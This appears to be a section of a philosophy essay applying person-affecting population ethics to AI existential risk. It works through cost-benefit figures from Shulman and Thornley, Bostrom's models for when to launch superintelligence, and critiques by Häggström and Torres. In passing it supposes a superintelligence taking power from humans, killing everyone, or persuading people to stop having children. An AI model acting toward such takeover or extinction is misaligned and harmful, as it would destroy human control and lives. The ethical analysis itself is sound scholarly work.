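They call a state of the world persistent if, once it comes about, we should expect it to last for an extremely long time. Extinction is one example. If the world could soon settle into either of two persistent states, one much better than the other, and we can change the odds, the effects of what we do now will not fade. Their main example in which people exist either way is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that greatly outperform humans in virtually every cognitive domain. Such a system might take power from humans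 and settle other planets in pursuit of its own goals. Or a dictator might use one to conquer the world, then hand control to a successor system built to pursue the dictator's goals. An AI ruler would not age and could monitor everyone, so its rule might last as long as civilisation does. Both futures could contain vast numbers of people or conscious machines, and our choices now might affect how well they live.

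Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at no less than 0.1 per cent over the century, and suppose that a billion dollars of careful spending would remove 1 per cent of that risk. If 10^14 lives are at stake, their lowest estimate, each 100 dollars does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same 100 dollars spent on bed nets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives.

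They made that comparison on the total view, and it doesn't carry over directly to a person-affecting view. If an AI system kills everyone and fills the galaxy with unconscious machinery, a believer in neutrality will treat that as extinction. Only the catastrophes that leave a large population behind still count. Suppose these make up one in a hundred and are as bad as the calculation assumes. Then 100 dollars does as much good as saving one life, which is still 40 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. So the reply can still hold after a large cut to the estimate, although every input is a rough guess.

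It also requires well-being in the distant future to matter as much as well-being now. Broome has a good argument for that. If we discounted well-being by date steeply enough to make the far future negligible, the thousands killed in Caesar's Gallic Wars would have been a far greater loss than the millions killed in the Second World War.

### A better future that benefits nobody

The non-identity problem is the more serious difficulty, since anything that improves civilisation's course will also change who is born. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge in a footnote that narrow person-affecting views do not support their reply, because on those views we can't rank outcomes that contain different people. They consider this a reason to reject narrow views. But Narveson's view is narrow, so their reply works mainly for people who have already rejected it in favour of a wider view.

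Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, makes this point against an earlier version of their paper. He accepts that a happier future would be better but denies that we must bring it about. In Southan's *Summary* of the argument, a woman named Hiroko can have no child, a mildly happy child or a different, gloriously happy child, and she will be equally content whatever she does. It seems that she may have no child instead of the gloriously happy one, and the mildly happy child instead of none. Mogensen concludes that she may have the mildly happy child even when she could have had the gloriously happy one. If she and her descendants always chose this way, the future would be mildly happy instead of glorious, and nobody would have done wrong.

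Mogensen explains this with the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to act and reasons that only justify acting. For example, we are not required to save a stranger at great risk to ourselves, but doing so can justify breaking an important promise. The happiness of future people might be a reason of the second kind. It could excuse us from some of our duties to people alive now if we devoted ourselves to the far future, but it would not oblige us to do so. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to do what is best when the stakes are high enough, the personal sacrifice is small and no serious moral constraint stands in the way. Mogensen doubts that large stakes have this effect. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup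 match. Many people think we should free him however many viewers there are, even if their enjoyment adds up to more good.

The argument about Hiroko depends on applying conclusions from her two paired choices to the choice among all three options. Frick would reject that step because his selection requirement permits her to have no child but forbids her to have the less happy of the two. Most people's judgement about Parfit's 14-year-old girl supports Frick. Mogensen's objection applies only to making good lives better. Someone whose life is full of suffering has a complaint whether or not they would have existed otherwise. Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper therefore bases the case on reducing the chance of a future with many bad lives, which he says matters on every plausible view. Bad lives also matter under Narveson's original Asymmetry.

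### The Asymmetry under uncertainty

If bad future lives count and good ones don't, extinction looks attractive, as it did in Beckstead's cases. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, shows how to hold the Asymmetry without this result. In his example, Adam stands for the present generation. He can exist alone at welfare level 10, or we can add Eve and Cain with good lives and Abel with a life slightly worse than nothing. Only Abel would have a complaint, so a theory based purely on complaints implies that we should add nobody. Thomas uses Gert's distinction to resist this. He argues that the good lives of Eve and Cain don't require us to create the three, but can justify creating Abel along with them.

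In a second case, Adam's welfare drops from 10 to 9 if the others exist. On what Thomas calls a soft view, their good lives can also justify this loss, while on a hard view we ought not to impose it. Thomas then develops a hard view that still counts improvements when different people are born. It weighs the welfare of those who will exist either way, and compares the other people in one outcome with an equal number in the other. If one outcome contains more people, the surplus counts only if their lives would be bad. To extend the theory to risky choices, Thomas replaces numbers and totals with expected numbers and expected totals. This is the only extension consistent with three principles about when two choices should be treated alike.

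Suppose a programme cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point and 10^16 good future lives are at stake. It adds 10^14 expected people, all of them surplus, so on this theory they count for nothing. We should pay only as much for the programme as the extra safety is worth to people who will exist anyway. Suppose another programme has a one-in-a-million chance of raising 10^16 future lives from level 5 to level 6, with the same expected number of people either way. The expected gain is 10^10 units, more than one for each person alive, and it counts in full. The theory's conclusions therefore conflict with Bostrom's about extinction but match Greaves and MacAskill's about lasting states of the world. The theory also avoids greedy neutrality, because it is a rule for choosing and does not rank outcomes as better or worse.

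With three or more options, this version of the Asymmetry can imply that we ought to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Thomas resolves such cycles with methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can also be cyclic. Other versions of the Asymmetry give less weight to improvements that change who is born, but Thomas thinks a great many of them support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

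### The price of neglecting the far future

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, asks what someone must give up to reject longtermism whatever the facts turn out to be. His central comparison is between making present people's lives great while later people's are merely okay, and leaving present people at okay while a much larger number of later, different people have great lives. A determined opponent of longtermism will say that the second outcome is never better, since nobody in it is better off than they would have been. Wilkinson derives a contradiction from this with four outcomes, in which 1 is a great life and 0 an okay one (the names are added here for clarity):

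| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Ella | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Great future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Third outcome | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Improved present | 1 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |

The opponent says that the great future is not better than the great present, because Ann, the only person in both, does worse in it. By the same reasoning, the third outcome is not better than the great future, because Dev does worse, and the great present is not better than the third outcome, because Ben does worse. If we can always rank outcomes with equal numbers of people, and "at least as good as" is transitive, the three must be equally good. An improved present, in which Cara's life is great instead of okay, is better than the great present, since the same people exist and one of them gains. It must therefore also be better than the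 third outcome. But Ben does worse in it than in the third outcome, so by the opponent's reasoning it is not better.

The opponent must deny transitivity, deny that an outcome is better when the same people exist and some gain while nobody loses, or deny that we can always rank outcomes with equal numbers of different people. A follower of Narveson would most likely choose the third option. It is consistent, but almost everything we do on a large scale changes who will be born, so someone who chose it could rarely call one policy better than another.

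An opponent might instead accept that a great future can be better, but object that our chance of bringing it about is tiny. Wilkinson starts with a great future that is certain, then lowers its probability in small steps, making the future people's lives vastly better each time. If every step is an improvement, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fantastic future ends up better than a certain benefit to everyone alive. To deny that every step is an improvement, one must hold that at some point no gain in well-being, however large, is worth a minute increase in risk. Many people will find that easier to accept than Wilkinson does, given the conclusion it avoids.

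Wilkinson extends these results to policies that make the future both better and more populous, as measures against extinction might. For several of the extended results he needs one more principle, that if an outcome is already better than the original, adding one extremely well-off person does not make it worse than the original. Narveson could almost accept this, since he allowed in 1973 that merely adding happy people can't make the world worse. But both outcomes in these comparisons contain future people, and the improvement comes from how well they live. Even Wilkinson's strongest set of principles, which implies that we should add up value across people, leaves open whether adding a life is ever an improvement.

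## What AI risk means for people alive today: two calculations

Bostrom noted in 2003 that his conclusion would look different on a person-affecting view. Because our choices change who is born later, he wrote, such a view in practice counts little about extinction except the 40 or so years of life it would take from each living person. He put that loss on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else.

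But Bostrom then added that if technology halted ageing, some people alive now might live to enjoy the settlement of space, and he thought it unwise to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. How much such a chance matters depends on how long those people would live. A 1 per cent chance of living 1,400 years instead of 40 adds about 14 years to someone's life expectancy, which leaves the stakes of extinction on much the same scale as before. A 1 per cent chance of living a billion years adds ten million years. Bostrom wasn't sure that extra years and resources would keep adding to well-being at the same rate. If they do, the stakes are astronomical for living people too, but speed matters as well as safety, because on a person-affecting view, unlike the total view, later people who enjoy the future can't take the place of those who die waiting for it.

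A person-affecting view can also count people who will exist whatever we do, and there may be very many of them. Suppose there are civilisations in distant galaxies. We can't change who is born there until some influence from Earth arrives, so everyone alive at that moment would have existed anyway. Our descendants could then make their lives better or worse. Or suppose a machine could copy a person's mind, and each copy would be a continuation of that person. The eight billion people alive today could then have trillions of continuations without anyone creating a new person. Both ideas are very speculative, and the second fails if copying someone ends that person's life and starts two others. But neutrality alone doesn't limit the stakes to eight billion ordinary lifetimes.

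### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley leave out all such possibilities and ask what the US government should spend for the sake of its own citizens. They set future generations aside for a political reason. They think the argument from vast numbers of future lives would justify too much, including extreme sacrifices for tiny cuts in existential risk. A government that followed this argument might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies deep underground, and voters would soon remove it.

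They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which puts a price on small changes in the risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra wages for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's range for 2021 starts at about $7 million.

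Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion and include prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people, by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would be at least five in nine. The programme would therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which comes to 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

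The benefits come later than the costs, so they have to be discounted. Shulman and Thornley make the assumptions as unfavourable as they can: all the money is spent at the start, all the benefit arrives after ten years, and the discount rate is 7 per cent a year. The discounted benefit is $646 billion. Americans who were alive in 2025 would get about 80 per cent of the years of life saved, a share worth $517 billion. So the programme is worth its cost even to Americans who care nothing for foreigners or later generations.

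The weak point is the assumed cut of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley claim that, of all the ways the world might be given our evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. This only restates the assumption. The cut is easier to judge against the size of the risk. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next 100 years: 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. The programme would have to remove about a twentieth of the ten-year risk.

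For living Americans, the programme breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.077 points, so the margin is thin. If the true risk were a tenth of what these estimates imply, the programme would have to remove more than 40 per cent of it to break even. But the authors think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that cut, a discount rate of 3 per cent and the Department of Transportation's main estimate of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

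The case is much stronger for AI alone, because work on AI safety and governance accounts for at most $10 billion of the budget. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to living Americans, then spending $10 billion breaks even with a cut of about 1 in 52,000. Ord's estimate of a 10 per cent risk from AI comes to just over 1 per cent per decade, and the spending would need to remove only about 1/540 of that.

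Recent estimates of the risk vary widely. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence, median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and between 38 and 51.4 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of some AI catastrophe. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date.

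These estimates are personal judgements, and a high risk doesn't show that money can reduce it. Someone might say 50 per cent because they expect safety research to fail. But the calculation doesn't depend on high estimates. If the risk over the decade were only 0.1 per cent, $10 billion would have to remove about 2 per cent of that risk, which is a modest reduction for a budget that size.

Longtermists can object that concern about extinction need not overshoot. Someone might think it terrible to be the generation that breaks a chain of thousands of generations, without adding up any future happiness. Or they might count everyone equally, whenever they live, and still limit what a government may take from some people to benefit others. Most of us already think something like this about foreigners. The objection is fair, and it shows that the overshoot comes from one longtermist argument,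 not from longtermism as such. But an official can't use either view to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government with strong longtermist aims would reduce existential risk only a little further, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later ones have less risk left to reduce. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 per cent. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point of risk if it comes first, but only a quarter of a point if another measure has already halved the other chance.

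The main exception is a refuge where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since it would save hardly anyone alive today. The authors would still let the public's wishes count. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. A follower of Narveson can accept this, because the spending would satisfy a wish of existing people.

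### When to launch superintelligence

Shulman and Thornley count only the dangers of AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts its possible benefits for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

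In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left if nobody ever launches a superintelligence. If somebody launches one now, everyone dies at once with probability x. Otherwise, people permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If success would give people only 60 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

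Besides launching now or never, we could wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's next model, 1 in 40 people die each year before the launch (m₀), 1 in 1,400 die each year after a successful one (m₁), and safety work shrinks the launch risk at a steady rate r. Rearranging his formula shows that life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, that point is about 19 per cent. By this measure, it is best for living people to accept almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies, because waiting longer would lose more years of life to ordinary deaths than the lower risk would save. If safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, the figure is about 3 per cent.

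Two changes make longer delays worthwhile. The first is to discount later years of life. If every year counts equally, 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40, but at a discount of 3 per cent a year they are worth less than twice as much. The 97 per cent limit then falls to about 44 per cent. The second is to count each extra year as worth a little less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for playing.

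Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, which favours launching sooner. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these delays for cases in which safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year:

| Assumptions | Best delay if risk starts at 20% | Best delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
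| 3% discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once developers have a finished system to test, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. Much longer delays could make sense if medicine improved without superintelligence. He suggests that if we became confident that ageing would soon slow by 90 per cent, we might wait 50 years and run less risk of dying in that time than we now run in ten.

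In 2003 Bostrom held that, on the total view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. His 2026 assumptions justify a much shorter delay. Suppose every year of life counts equally and the launch risk is already low. Cutting that risk by one percentage point adds 14 years to each living person's life expectancy, which is 1 per cent of 1,400. Delaying by a year reduces it by 34 years, because a 1-in-40 chance of missing the 1,400 years takes away 35 and the year spent waiting adds one back. One percentage point therefore justifies a delay of 14/34 of a year, or about five months. At a launch risk of 50 per cent it justifies about ten months, since people have less to lose by waiting. Even if success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the justified delay at low risk would be little more than a year.

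Neutrality therefore affects the case for safety research differently from the case for a long pause. Safety research that delays nothing is still well worth its cost, and even more so if living people might gain centuries of life by avoiding a catastrophe. A long pause loses almost nothing of value on the total view, but it could deprive most people now alive of their chance of a longer life.

### What living people want

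Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, agrees that an aligned superintelligence could probably extend life radically, but is appalled by how Bostrom uses this. He complains that Bostrom studies only people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper, which might come too late. He also objects that the calculation replaces what people want with what would give them the most well-being. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

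Bostrom thinks that people's wishes for one another's sake roughly cancel out. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers. This works for relatives who are already alive, but not for the wish to have descendants or the wish that humanity should survive, because no one has an opposite wish. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may care about possible future generations, but his models leave this out.

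The omission makes a large difference. In the first row of the table, where the starting risk is 20 per cent, life expectancy is highest, at about 1,120 years, if the launch comes after eight months. If people would give up a tenth of that to make humanity's survival more likely, then on the same formula they could wait about 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. They might accept this simply because they want humanity to continue, even if they don't think that extra people make the world better. A person-affecting view can count the frustration of that wish as a loss to them.

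Another objection starts from Bostrom's remark that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a deal would kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the deal passes the same test as a gamble with a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. Most people would find the deal monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the gamble is worse, because the deal leaves survivors who could have children.

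A defender of the model can point out that everyone shares the same fate in the gamble, whereas the deal sacrifices most people for a few. Choosing victims and killing them may also be worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. And Bostrom claims only that a launch below the limit would raise life expectancy, not that it would be right. But the deal shows that a gain in average life expectancy can't by itself justify imposing a risk of death on people.

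That leaves the question of who may impose the risk. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström thinks a launch should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. He says that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm, such as pushing development into secret military projects. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless message. He has a point, since Bostrom also writes in his abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which readers will naturally take as advice.

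The models also include no outcome of a failed launch worse than death. If a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, kept others alive in misery for centuries, people alive today would have far more than 40 years to lose. Longer lives would then make the bad outcomes worse as well as the good ones better, and even a small chance of such misery could justify a longer delay.

### Whether extinction would be bad in itself

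Bostrom's calculations measure the harm of extinction by the years of life people lose. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) asks what else might be bad about extinction, and distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. Torres attributes such a view to Narveson and, with some qualifications, shares it. On further-loss views, it is also bad that there are no more people, or no more art and science. Pro-extinctionists think the world would be better without us, though most oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

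Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children. There is nothing wrong with the result on an equivalence view, but it is a tragedy on most further-loss views. If the superintelligence kills everyone violently, both sides agree it is terrible. Torres adds that the last people might suffer in a way victims of other disasters do not, because they would know that everyone they loved and everything they worked for was about to disappear. Bostrom's models don't include that suffering, but a supporter of neutrality can count all of it.

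Neutrality makes one kind of AI catastrophe look worse. Torres points out that some longtermists define humanity broadly enough to include artificial successors, so a superintelligence could wipe out our species without causing "human extinction" in their sense. Suppose it killed everyone and created trillions of happy conscious machines. On the total view, the machines' happiness could outweigh the loss of eight billion human lives, but Narveson's view implies that it could not make up for the loss of even one, because it would not benefit anyone who died.
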